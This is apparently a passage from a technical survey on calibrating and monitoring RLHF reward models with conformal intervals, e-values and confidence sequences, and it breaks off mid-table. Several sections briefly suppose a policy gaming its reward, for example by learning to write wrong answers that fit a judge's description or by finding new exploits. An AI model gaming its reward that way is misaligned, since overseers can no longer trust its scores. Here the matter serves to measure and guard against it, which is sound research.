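A reward model's calibration depends on which language model wrote the responses it scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. These models overestimated that chance, and did so more on harder problems and on solutions written by weaker language models.

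A reward can also stay calibrated during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge to reward a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and checked each of the policy's 25,600 answers against an answer key. The judge's calibration data included none of this policy's answers, but the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy over 100 training steps. This was a short run with a small policy and checkable answers. In open-ended tasks, developers would need human labels on the policy's outputs to find out whether the reward stayed calibrated.

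### A conformal interval for a reward

Conformal prediction promises more than calibration because it gives a coverage probability for a new case, whatever the quality of the reward model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to datasets in which each response has a numerical rating. With 20 slices and a 90% target, their method works like this:

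1. Train the reward model to predict 21 cut-off points for each response. They divide the rating scale into 20 slices, each of which should have a 5% chance of containing the rating. The middle cut-off point serves as the reward.
2. Set aside some rated responses for calibration. For each one, find the smallest number $m$ such that the narrowest run of $m$ neighbouring slices contains the actual rating.
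3. Sort these numbers and take the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of calibration responses. With 999 responses and $\alpha = 10\%$, this is the 900th.
4. For a new response, report the narrowest run of that many slices.

If the predicted cut-off points were perfect, 18 slices would be enough for 90% coverage. If the reward model is overconfident, the 900th number might be 19 instead, which would widen all the intervals.

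The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new response is exchangeable with the 999 others, its number is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th of the others. The argument also requires each longer run of slices to contain the shorter ones. This condition can fail when ratings have two peaks, as they might when some people love a response and others hate it.

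The interval is meant to contain a person's rating, not the true reward. If people disagree about a response, its interval will be wide even when the reward model predicts the split exactly, so the width reflects both epistemic uncertainty and disagreement between raters.

The 90% is also an average over all responses. *HappyMap* (2023) gives an extreme example in which the interval contains every number for 90% of inputs and only zero for the rest, which still meets a 90% target. Pan and colleagues prove that their coverage also approaches 90% for nearly every individual response, but the proof assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution, that the predicted cut-off points approach the true ones, and that the distribution of ratings has a single peak.

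Pan and colleagues tested whether narrow intervals identify good predictions. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, the reward model explained 54% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 99% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods reached 53%, 77% and 96%, and choosing half the responses at random gave 36%, 56% and 85%. Interval width is therefore useful for ranking predictions by reliability, though the gains over the best alternatives are small. Pan and colleagues also propose giving responses with wide intervals less influence on the policy, but their experiments are offline, and they don't report how often the intervals contained the rating.

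### From observed labels to hidden rewards

Most preference data are comparisons, not ratings, and nobody observes the true reward difference between two responses. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) infers a set of plausible reward differences from comparisons alone.

They train a pilot policy on some of the comparisons and use others for conformal calibration. This gives a set of plausible labels for each new pair: "A wins", "B wins", both, or occasionally neither. The set misses the actual label with probability at most $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues then keep every reward difference under which the label would fall in the set with probability at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$. (If the label set is empty, they keep all differences.)

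If $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 2\%$, then $\gamma/\alpha = 20\%$. When the label set contains only "A wins", the method keeps the reward differences that give A at least an 80% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these are differences of at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. When the set contains both labels, the method keeps every difference.

The resulting set misses the true difference for at most 10% of pairs. When it misses, the label has more than a 20% chance of falling outside its own set. If it missed for more than 10% of pairs, more than 2% of all labels would fall outside their sets, which contradicts the conformal guarantee.

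This route from labels to rewards can give an uninformative result. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time in every pair, a label set must include both labels to contain the true one 98% of the time, so the method can't rule out any reward difference. The guarantee also depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. If the model's probabilities are off by $\Delta$ on average, the bound on the miss rate becomes $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$. With the numbers above, an average error of two percentage points doubles the bound from 10% to 20%.

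Liu and colleagues train the final policy against the worst reward difference in each set, which can add a bias. When the reward differences in a set correspond to at least an 80% chance that response A is preferred, the objective favours a policy whose implied preference for A is exactly 80%, even if the true chance is 99%. They prove that, in the worst case, training on more unlabelled prompts doesn't remove this bias.

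Liu and colleagues tested the method on rankings of six responses with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. At the same target coverage, its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller than those of ordinary DPO, and its accuracy on pairs was 66.6% compared with 66.5%. These sets are for observable rankings. The true rewards in real data are unknown, so nobody can check directly how often the reward sets contain them. The method works on fixed data, and they leave training with new comparisons to future work.

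### Optimising the policy after calibration

Both guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration data, and optimising the policy can quickly break that exchangeability. Suppose 100 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of 1.645 on either side of the score contains the true reward for 90% of randomly chosen responses. If the policy instead submits the response with the highest score, the interval contains its true reward only if none of the 100 errors is above 1.645, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Choosing by score has reduced the coverage from 90% to 0.6% without any change to the reward model, prompts or interval.

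The miss rate can rise only slightly if the policy changes little. If the new policy makes no response more than $w$ times as likely as the old policy did, its miss rate is at most $w$ times the old policy's. With $w = 1.5$, a 10% miss rate can rise to at most 15%. But picking the best of 100 responses can make a response up to 100 times as likely, and the bound for a 10% miss rate is then above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

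*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a small policy change can void the conformal guarantee if developers use the calibration data to choose the new policy. Existing conformal methods can correct for a shift to a policy fixed in advance. But if developers calibrate several candidates and choose the most aggressive one that looks safe, they favour candidates whose risk the data happened to understate.

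### Recalibrating on fresh outputs

The most direct fix is to freeze the new policy, label a random sample of its outputs and recalibrate on that sample. This restores exchangeability without any assumption about how the policy changed.

Recalibrating for a new dataset may not take many labels. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) used conformal calibration to decide whether a language model should answer a question or abstain. After calibration on an easier dataset, two of the models had error rates several times the target on a harder one. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought the error back under control in every case, although the models then answered fewer questions.

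However, coverage can vary widely between small calibration sets, because the guarantee averages over all the sets that developers might have drawn. With 25 labels and a 90% target, coverage averages about 92%, but roughly one set in 11 gives an interval with less than 85% coverage. For a target of $1-\alpha$, if there are fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ labels (9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%), the only valid interval contains every possible value.

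The guarantee lapses as soon as the policy changes again, and it applies to each round separately, not to all rounds at once.

The labelled outputs also have to be a random sample. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a learned predictor scores proposals during training. Between training segments, the method runs some of the highest-scoring proposals and adds the real results to the predictor's records. This is a sensible way to correct the most harmful overestimates, but standard conformal calibration on those results wouldn't be valid because they don't represent the policy's ordinary outputs.

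### Reweighting the old labels

Developers can also keep the old labels and give more weight to those whose responses resemble the current policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues used probability ratios as weights, but these ratios can become very large. Calculating them also requires the probability that the original policy gave to every labelled response, a requirement the researchers list as a limitation.

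*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) instead weights calibration responses by a coarser description. A language-model judge reduces each response to a few features, and a classifier estimates how much more common each combination of features is under the current policy. If a combination has become twice as common, calibration responses with that combination get twice the weight. The estimates require new outputs from the policy at every iteration, but no new labels.

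The method also counts the new response as a possible miss, with its own weight. If there are 100 calibration responses with weight 1 each and the new response has weight 20, that possible miss makes up 20/120, or 17%, of the total weight. This is more than the 10% allowance, so the interval expands to the whole reward range. An interval this wide shows that the old labels contain too little relevant information.

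Lee and colleagues checked coverage on a toy task in which a small GPT-2 policy had to learn which candidate ranked highest. Eight training methods used intervals built this way, and the intervals' coverage over the whole of training was between 92.6% and 94.4%, above the 90% target. But the resulting policies' accuracy ranged from 20% to 39%, so good coverage didn't ensure a good policy.

The weighting is valid only if responses with the same features are about equally good under both policies, and overoptimisation can make that false. Suppose 80% of the answers that the judge describes as complete and clearly argued were correct under the first policy. If a later policy learns to write wrong answers that fit the same description, the weights can't correct for the change, because they depend only on how often each policy's answers fit the description.

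### Updating after every label

Online conformal methods avoid assumptions about the policy altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the target level after each label. In a simpler version, which Gui, Barber and Ma analyse in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), the interval is the prediction plus or minus a threshold $q_t$, with the update

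$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If prediction errors are always between 0 and $B$, the threshold stays bounded, because any threshold above $B$ covers every label and then falls. The number of misses therefore never differs from its target by more than $(B+\eta)/\eta$, which is 21 for $B = 1$. After 1,000 labels the miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of 10%, and after 10,000 it is within 0.21 points, however the policy reacts to the intervals.

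This tight control makes the intervals worse when the policy isn't changing. Over 10,000 independent labels, even an ideal 90% interval misses 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the count within 21 of 1,000, the update must make some intervals too wide and others too narrow. Gui and colleagues prove that this extra error is avoidable, up to a constant factor, if the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Their algorithm uses an ordinary conformal interval and overrides it only when the average is about to leave the permitted range.

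A correct long-run miss rate still allows long runs of misses. If the threshold has fallen close to zero when the policy finds a new exploit, about 22 labels in a row can fall outside the interval before it is wide enough. The miss rate is also averaged only over the responses that people label. The rate on the rest should be similar if people label a random 1% of the policy's outputs, but it could be quite different if they label the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most.

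## E-values and confidence sequences

Statisticians can keep a test valid under any stopping rule by treating it as a series of bets. A tester who doubts a claim about a reward model bets against it, one label at a time, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. If the tester multiplies their money many times over, either the claim is false or something very unlikely has happened.

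### A bet against the reward model

Suppose a developer claims that people disagree with a reward model on at most 20% of pairs. For now, the policy and the reward model stay fixed, and each pair is drawn at random from the policy's outputs. A tester starts with 1 dollar and, before each label arrives, can bet that it will show a disagreement. A winning bet pays five times the stake. The bet is fair if the true disagreement rate is 20%, and the tester loses money on average if the rate is lower.

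The tester stakes 20% of current wealth every time. Starting from 1 dollar, an agreement leaves 80 cents, while a disagreement leaves the same 80 cents plus a payout of 1 dollar. So each agreement multiplies wealth by 0.8 and each disagreement by 1.8. If the true rate is $p$, the average multiplier is

$$1.8\,p + 0.8\,(1-p) = 0.8 + p,$$

which is exactly 1 at a rate of 20% and less than 1 at any lower rate. Two labels at a rate of 20% give these results:

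| Labels | Probability | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two disagreements | 4% | 3.24 |
| One of each | 32% | 1.44 |
| Two agreements | 64% | 0.64 |

The average wealth is $0.04 \times 3.24 + 0.32 \times 1.44 + 0.64 \times 0.64 = 1$. The tester usually loses money, but the less frequent gains are large enough to offset the losses.

An *e-value* is the payoff of a 1-dollar bet against a hypothesis. Formally, it is a statistic $E \ge 0$ whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the hypothesis allows. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, such as a tester's accumulated wealth from these bets.

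Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) warn in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a sequence of e-values isn't automatically an e-process. Suppose the tester bets a new dollar on every label and reports only the latest payoff, which is 5 or 0. Each payoff is an e-value, but a tester who stops at the first disagreement will always report 5. Reinvesting the payoff instead of betting a new dollar prevents this, because earlier losses stay in the total.

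### Ville's inequality

If the claim is true, the tester's wealth $W_t$ has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, however long the game goes on. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

$$P\Big(W_t \ge \frac1\alpha \text{ for some } t\Big) \le \alpha.$$

To sketch the proof, let $q$ be the chance that wealth ever reaches 20, and suppose the tester stops betting as soon as it does. Final wealth is at least 20 with probability $q$ and at least zero otherwise, so its average is at least $20q$. But no stopping rule can make a series of fair or unfavourable bets profitable on average, so the average is at most the starting wealth of 1. Therefore $q \le 1/20$.

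The argument relies on wealth never becoming negative. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and eventually come out ahead, even in a fair game. Ville called his result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and tries to win the casino's entire 20 dollars will rarely succeed.

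The true false-alarm rate is usually a little below 5%, because wealth tends to jump past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) simulated a similar test on a fair coin and got a false alarm 4% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that the threshold is also stricter than necessary for a test with a known last label, because the 5% covers a test that never ends.

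Ramdas and Wang prove that every test with this kind of guarantee is equivalent to tracking some e-process and rejecting the null hypothesis when it reaches $1/\alpha$, so betting is a fairly general approach.

If wealth reaches 20 and then falls to 5, the rejection at the 5% level still stands. But anyone who continues the game has to start from 5, because the highest wealth so far is not an e-value.

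### How much to stake

Suppose the true disagreement rate is 35%. The average multiplier is 1.15, but this overstates how fast the tester's wealth typically grows, because gains and losses multiply. Typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier:

$$0.35 \ln 1.8 + 0.65 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0607 \text{ per label}.$$

Wealth reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, which takes about $3.00/0.0607 \approx 49$ labels. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that this kind of ratio gives the average stopping time of a test with well-chosen bets, up to a correction that matters less as the threshold rises. Individual runs vary widely. About one in five reaches a wealth of 20 within 20 labels, and a little over one in ten needs more than 100.

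To find the best stake, let $f$ be the fraction of wealth staked on each label. A disagreement multiplies wealth by $1+4f$ and an agreement by $1-f$, so the growth per label is

$$p\ln(1+4f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $f = (p-0.2)/0.8$. The best stake is 18.75% at a true rate of 35%, and the 20% stake in the example would be best at a true rate of 36%.

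| True disagreement rate | Best stake | Labels to reach 20 with the best stake | Labels with a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25% | 406 | Wealth usually shrinks |
| 30% | 12.5% | 106 | 149 |
| 35% | 18.75% | 49 | 49 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 13 | 16 |

With the best stake, the multipliers are $p/0.2$ for a disagreement and $(1-p)/0.8$ for an agreement. Each is a likelihood ratio, the label's probability at rate $p$ divided by its probability at 20%.

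A tester can lose money even when the claim is false. For example, if the true rate is 25%, a 20% stake is too large and wealth usually shrinks. Low wealth is therefore not evidence that the claim is true. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with a tester who never bets.

A tester who bets all their wealth on every label gets the highest average wealth, but a single agreement leaves them with nothing. If the true disagreement rate is 35%, the chance of having any wealth left after ten labels is about 1 in 36,000. Ramdas and Wang therefore recommend maximising the average logarithm of wealth instead of the average wealth.

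The tester doesn't know the true disagreement rate, but can estimate it from the labels as they arrive. One option is to use the stake that would have produced the fastest growth on the labels so far. If the labels are independent and have the same disagreement rate, this strategy's growth rate approaches that of the best fixed stake.

### What the next bet may depend on

With a stake of $f$, the average multiplier is $1 + f(5p-1)$. If $p$ is at most 20%, this is at most 1 for every $f$ between 0 and 1. The tester can therefore use all the earlier labels to choose the next stake, and the 5% guarantee still holds.

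The tester may also use earlier labels to choose the next pair, as long as the claim covers that pair. Suppose the developer claims that the disagreement rate is at most 20% on *every* topic. The tester might begin with cooking, notice several errors on tax law and switch to that. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is at most 1 whichever topic the tester picks. Wealth of 20 would then be evidence that the rate is above 20% on some topic, but not that the average rate over all topics is above 20%.

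Neither the pair nor the stake may depend on the label about to arrive. Suppose the tester could see each label in advance, and staked everything before a disagreement and nothing before an agreement. Each disagreement would multiply wealth by 5, and each agreement would leave it unchanged. At a true disagreement rate of 20%, the average multiplier would be $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$. Two disagreements would take wealth to 25, so the test would reject any reward model that people disagreed with twice.

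Training software can leak labels in less obvious ways. If developers update the reward model on a batch of labels and then check whether it agrees with them, it will agree too often, and the test may miss real errors. If they discard some pairs as unclear after seeing that the model agreed with the labels, the test will give too many false alarms. Developers can prevent both problems by recording the pair, the reward model's prediction and the stake before requesting the label.

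Clinical trial designers have used a similar rule for more than thirty years. In *adaptive designs*, researchers can change a trial's size or treatments after looking at interim data, as long as they specify each stage before its data arrive. Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that these designs are formally equivalent to testing with sequential e-values.

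Suppose the tester's wealth is 6 and they can afford one more batch of labels. By this equivalence, they may run any ordinary test on the new batch with a false-positive rate of up to $6/20 = 30\%$, and the error rate for the whole procedure will still be at most 5%. This amounts to betting all 6 dollars on a payoff of 20 or nothing. The bet uses the remaining error budget efficiently, but if the test does not reject, the tester has no wealth left to continue.

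### From tests to a confidence sequence

To estimate the disagreement rate, the tester can play a separate game against every possible rate from 0% to 100%, using the same labels in every game. The tester rejects a rate as soon as the wealth in its game reaches 20, and the rates not yet rejected form the confidence set $C_t$.

Only one of these games has a true hypothesis, so no correction for the number of games is necessary. The true rate's game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so

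$$P(\text{the true rate is in } C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 95\%.$$

A sequence of sets with this property is a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary confidence interval has a separate 95% guarantee for each sample size, while a confidence sequence has a single 95% guarantee that covers all sample sizes at once. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that covering the truth at all times simultaneously is equivalent to covering it at every stopping time. A team can therefore keep collecting data until the sequence shows that a new policy is better than the old one, then deploy it immediately.

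Each game needs a betting strategy. A convenient one is to spread the initial dollar evenly over bets suited to every possible true rate $q$, and let each part grow or shrink separately. After $n$ labels with $k$ disagreements, the total wealth in the game against rate $p$ is

$$W_n(p) = \int_0^1 \frac{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}\,dq = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

The denominator on the right is also the posterior density that a Bayesian would assign to the rate after starting with a uniform prior. So the confidence sequence contains every rate whose posterior density is more than one-twentieth of its prior density. This turns a Bayesian posterior into an error bar with a guarantee that holds for a single fixed true rate. A poor prior makes the bar wider but doesn't invalidate it. Chugg and colleagues credit this method of mixtures to Herbert Robbins.

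The method also works when each label gives a graded error $X$ between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean error is $\mu$, the tester multiplies wealth by $1+\lambda(X-\mu)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size and direction of the bet. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, errors of 1 and 0 give the multipliers 1.8 and 0.8 from the earlier example, and an error of 0.5 gives 1.3. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) builds confidence sequences from such bets.

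With 95% probability, every set contains the true rate, so their overlap does too. The tester can report the overlap, which never gets wider as labels arrive. If the overlap becomes empty, either this is one of the 5% of cases where at least one set misses the true rate, or an assumption is wrong. For example, the disagreement rate may have changed because someone updated the policy.

### The price in width

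The table compares this confidence sequence with an ordinary 95% interval when people disagree with the reward model on exactly 20% of the labelled pairs.

| Labels | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 9.3% to 34.8% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 17.5% to 22.5% | 15.7% to 24.8% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% | 18.5% to 21.6% | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 19.8% to 20.2% | 19.5% to 20.5% | 2.1 |

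The confidence sequence needs about 3,700 labels to become as narrow as the ordinary interval is at 1,000. The extra labels are expensive when people provide them, but the ordinary interval is valid only if the developer planned on exactly 1,000 labels from the start.

An ordinary interval's width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while the width of this sequence shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. More refined constructions achieve $\sqrt{\log\log n/n}$, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues also obtain for data from a system that learns as it collects them. The difference between these rates matters little at realistic sample sizes, where the choice of prior has more effect. With normally distributed data, for example, a sequence with a prior tuned for 1,000 labels is 1.95 times as wide as the ordinary interval at 100 labels, 1.55 times as wide at 1,000 and 1.66 times as wide at 10,000.

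Developers who can commit to a schedule of checks can use narrower intervals. If they plan ten checks and give each a tenth of the 5% error budget, the intervals need to be only 1.43 times as wide as ordinary ones.

Stopping early can save more labels than the stricter threshold adds. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best fixed-sample test with 5% error rates in both directions needs 280 tosses and rejects fairness at 154 heads. A betting test that rejects fairness when wealth reaches 20 would need 162 heads to reject at toss 280. But it usually stops much sooner, either because wealth has reached 20 or because wealth has fallen to 0.05 and the test ends without rejecting. On average it took 139 tosses when the coin was biased and 138 when it was fair.

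### Combining evidence

E-values can be multiplied together if they are *sequential*, meaning that each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results. Suppose one team finishes a study of the 20% claim with an e-value of 5, and another team decides to collect new labels because that result looks promising. If the second team gets an e-value of 4, the combined e-value is 20, which is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level even though both teams were free to stop or continue as they liked.

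Multiplying e-values from the same labels can produce false evidence. Suppose the tester places the 20% bet twice and multiplies the results. Each disagreement then multiplies the total by 3.24, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.64. If the true disagreement rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 1.16, and after 50 labels the product averages about 1,670.

The safe way to combine dependent e-values is to average them. If two e-values each have an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, however they depend on each other. Ramdas and Wang show that if a rule treats all the e-values alike and is valid under every kind of dependence, it cannot improve on the plain average when the result is above 1, which is the case that matters.

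Averaging also lets a tester who can't decide between two stakes hedge by putting 50 cents into each strategy and adding up the results. The total is always at least half of what the better strategy would have earned with the whole dollar. At a true rate of 35%, making up for that factor of two takes about 11 extra labels.

Testing many claims requires dividing the error level among them. Suppose a developer claims that the disagreement rate is at most 20% in each of ten languages. To keep the chance of any false rejection at 5%, the tester tests each language at the 0.5% level, which raises the wealth needed to reject a claim from 20 to 200. Wealth grows exponentially when the claim is false, so the number of labels needed rises by much less than a factor of ten. At a true rate of 35%, it rises from 49 to about 87 per language.

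The shares don't have to be equal, so the 5% budget can cover an unlimited number of claims. A developer who tests a new reward model every round can give round $t$ an error level of $5\%/(t(t+1))$, because these levels add up to 5%. At round 100 the e-value threshold is 202,000, which takes about 200 labels to reach if the true rate is 35%.

Plain division is often stricter than necessary. Suppose the tester has an e-value of 30 for Welsh and 25 for Basque. With two languages the threshold is 40, so plain division rejects neither claim. Ramdas and Wang describe a better rule, which rejects a claim if its e-value is at least 20 and the average of its e-value with those of any group of other claims is also at least 20. Here the average is 27.5, so the tester can reject both claims. The rule works because any false rejection would require the average e-value of all the *true* claims to be at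 least 20. That average is itself an e-value, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

### Wrong hypotheses, labels and targets

Rejecting a hypothesis doesn't prove the alternative the tester had in mind. The 20% stake is ideal for a disagreement rate of 36%, but reaching 20 dollars with it is evidence only that the rate is above 20%.

A confidence sequence also doesn't correct wrong assumptions behind the quantity it estimates. For example, it may correctly bound the share of people who prefer one response to another, but converting that share into a reward difference still relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

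Biased or careless labels are just as misleading. Suppose labellers accidentally click the wrong response in 10% of pairs, and the reward model disagrees with their real preferences in 15%. The recorded disagreement rate will be $0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 22\%$. With the best stake for that rate, the tester would typically reject the 20% claim after about 2,500 labels, even though the true disagreement rate is only 15%. More labels of the same kind would narrow the confidence sequence around 22%.

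A badly chosen target causes a similar problem. If people label only the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, the reward model might be wrong on 40% of those pairs but only 15% of the policy's outputs overall. Wealth would soon reach 20, and the resulting conclusion would be correct for the labelled pairs but wrong for the policy's average output.

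## Confidence sequences for the reward function itself

A tester can estimate a single number, such as a disagreement rate, by playing a separate betting game against every value it could have. The same approach works for a reward model's last layer, with one game against every possible set of weights. The sets of weights that these games don't rule out limit the reward difference between any two responses, including responses the policy hasn't written yet. These limits would suit continual training well, but they can widen quickly with the number of features, and they depend on assumptions that a training loop tends to break.

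### Keeping every list of weights that fits well enough

Take the features as fixed again, with $\theta$ for the last-layer weights and $z_i$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. After $t$ comparisons, the total loss of $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^t -\log\sigma(\theta^\top z_i).$$

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights $\theta^*$ belong to the following set at every $t$ at once:

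$$C_t = \Big\{\theta : \|\theta\| \le S,\;\; \mathcal{L}_t(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_t(\hat\theta_t) \le \beta_t\Big\}, \qquad \beta_t = \log\frac1\delta + d\,\log\max\Big(e, \frac{2eSL_t}{d}\Big).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\hat\theta_t$ is the best fit, the list of weights with the lowest total loss among those of length at most $S$.
- $S$ is a limit on the length of $\theta^*$, which developers have to know in advance.
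- $d$ is the number of features.
- $L_t$ is the steepest rate at which the total loss can change as $\theta$ moves. If every feature vector has length at most 1, a difference $z_i$ has length at most 2, so each comparison adds at most 2 to $L_t$.
- $\beta_t$ is the slack: how much worse than the best fit a list of weights can be and still stay in the set. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms.

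Developers can choose each pair based on all earlier labels and stop whenever they like. The theorem only requires that each label follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights $\theta^*$.

To get an error bar for a pair with feature difference $z$, developers find the smallest and largest values of $\theta^\top z$ over the set. The set is convex, so this is a tractable optimisation problem. If $\theta^*$ is in the set, the intervals for all pairs contain their true values $\theta^{*\top} z$ simultaneously, so an interval is still correct when developers choose the pair because of its score.

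For the earlier reward model with weight $a$ for length and $b$ for bullet points, people labelled 10,000 pairs that differed by one unit of both, and chose the longer, bulleted answer 73% of the time. With $S = 10$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the slack is about 29 nats, and the interval for $a+b$ runs from 0.82 to 1.17. The interval for $a$ alone runs from −6.6 to 7.6, because the labels constrain only $a+b$. Without the bound $S$ on the norm of $(a, b)$, it would be infinite.

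The proof uses a betting argument. Suppose a tester bets one dollar using the probabilities implied by a list of weights $\theta$, at odds that are fair under $\theta^*$. The dollar becomes $e^{\mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta)}$, which is a martingale whichever pairs the developers pick. Now suppose the tester spreads the starting dollar evenly over all lists of length at most $S$. By Ville's inequality, the tester's total wealth has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$.

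Now count only the money placed near $\hat\theta_t$. Shrink the whole ball of weights towards $\hat\theta_t$ by a factor $c$. This small copy received $c^d$ of the starting dollar. Every list in it is within $2Sc$ of $\hat\theta_t$, so its loss is at most $2SL_tc$ higher. Total wealth is therefore at least $c^d e^{\mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*) - \mathcal{L}_t(\hat\theta_t) - 2SL_tc}$, and as long as it stays below $1/\delta$,

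$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*) - \mathcal{L}_t(\hat\theta_t) < \log\frac1\delta + d\log\frac1c + 2SL_tc.$$

Choosing $c = d/(2SL_t)$, or $c = 1$ if that is smaller, gives a bound no larger than $\beta_t$.

This improves on earlier results, whose slack contained $S\log(1/\delta)$ or grew exponentially with $S$. In Lee, Yun and Jun's simulations, the set was among the tightest they compared.

### The price of 4,096 features

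Take the 4,096 features of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, $S = 10$, which allows reward differences of up to 20, and 100,000 comparisons, so that $L_t$ is at most 200,000. Then

$$\beta_t = \log 20 + 4096\,\log\frac{2e \times 10 \times 200{,}000}{4096} \approx 3 + 4096 \times 7.88 \approx 32{,}300 \text{ nats}.$$

The confidence level contributes only 3 nats of the slack, and the number of features contributes the rest. In the proof, $c$ is about 0.001, so the tester placed less than one part in $10^{12{,}000}$ of the dollar near the best fit, and the slack has to offset that.

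The slack is 0.32 nats per comparison. If all the weights are zero, nobody prefers any response to any other, and the log loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per comparison. If the best fit gives one response in every pair a 73% chance of being preferred, and that probability is right, its loss is 0.58 nats. The all-zero weights are then only 0.11 nats worse, which is within the slack, so they stay in the set. This means 100,000 human judgements with a clear pattern aren't enough to rule out that people have no preferences at all. That would take about 340,000.

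The next table adds a best case, where all the comparisons are of the same pair and its true reward difference is 1. After 100,000 labels, an ordinary 95% interval for that difference would run from 0.99 to 1.01.

| Features | Comparisons | Slack in nats | Slack per comparison | Interval for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 32,300 | 0.32 | −0.7 to 3.2 |
| 512 | 100,000 | 5,100 | 0.051 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
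| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 41,700 | 0.042 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 512 | 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 0.0063 | 0.75 to 1.26 |

More data helps, because the total slack grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But the guarantee in the first row, though it holds, is too loose to be useful. By contrast, with 400 labels on a single pair, 292 of them for the same response, the betting method for a simple percentage puts the reward difference between about 0.6 and 1.4. That method doesn't use the features, so it doesn't need a wider interval to account for them.

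Lee, Yun and Jun also offer a version that needs no optimisation, where each interval is the best estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both versions to data that mix pairwise comparisons with ratings of single responses. With the numbers in the first row, the multiple for comparisons would be about 1,160, instead of the 1.96 used for an ordinary interval.

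### Turning a posterior into a confidence sequence

Much of that slack comes from a worst-case formula. A Bayesian reward head makes it possible to calculate a slack that fits the data. Let $\pi_0(\theta)$ be the prior density and $\pi_t(\theta)$ the exact posterior density after $t$ labels. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that the ratio $\pi_0/\pi_t$, evaluated at the true weights, is a martingale. The set

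$$C_t = \Big\{\theta : \frac{\pi_0(\theta)}{\pi_t(\theta)} < \frac1\delta\Big\}$$

is therefore a confidence sequence for any prior that gives some density to the truth. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability that the Bayesian gave to the labels, divided by the probability that $\theta$ gives them. So it is the wealth of a tester who bets against $\theta$ using the Bayesian's own predictions. The method with a uniform prior on the disagreement rate was a special case.

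With a standard normal prior on each weight, the length-and-bullets example now has three sets of intervals:

| Method | Interval for $a+b$ | Interval for $a$ alone |
|---|---|---|
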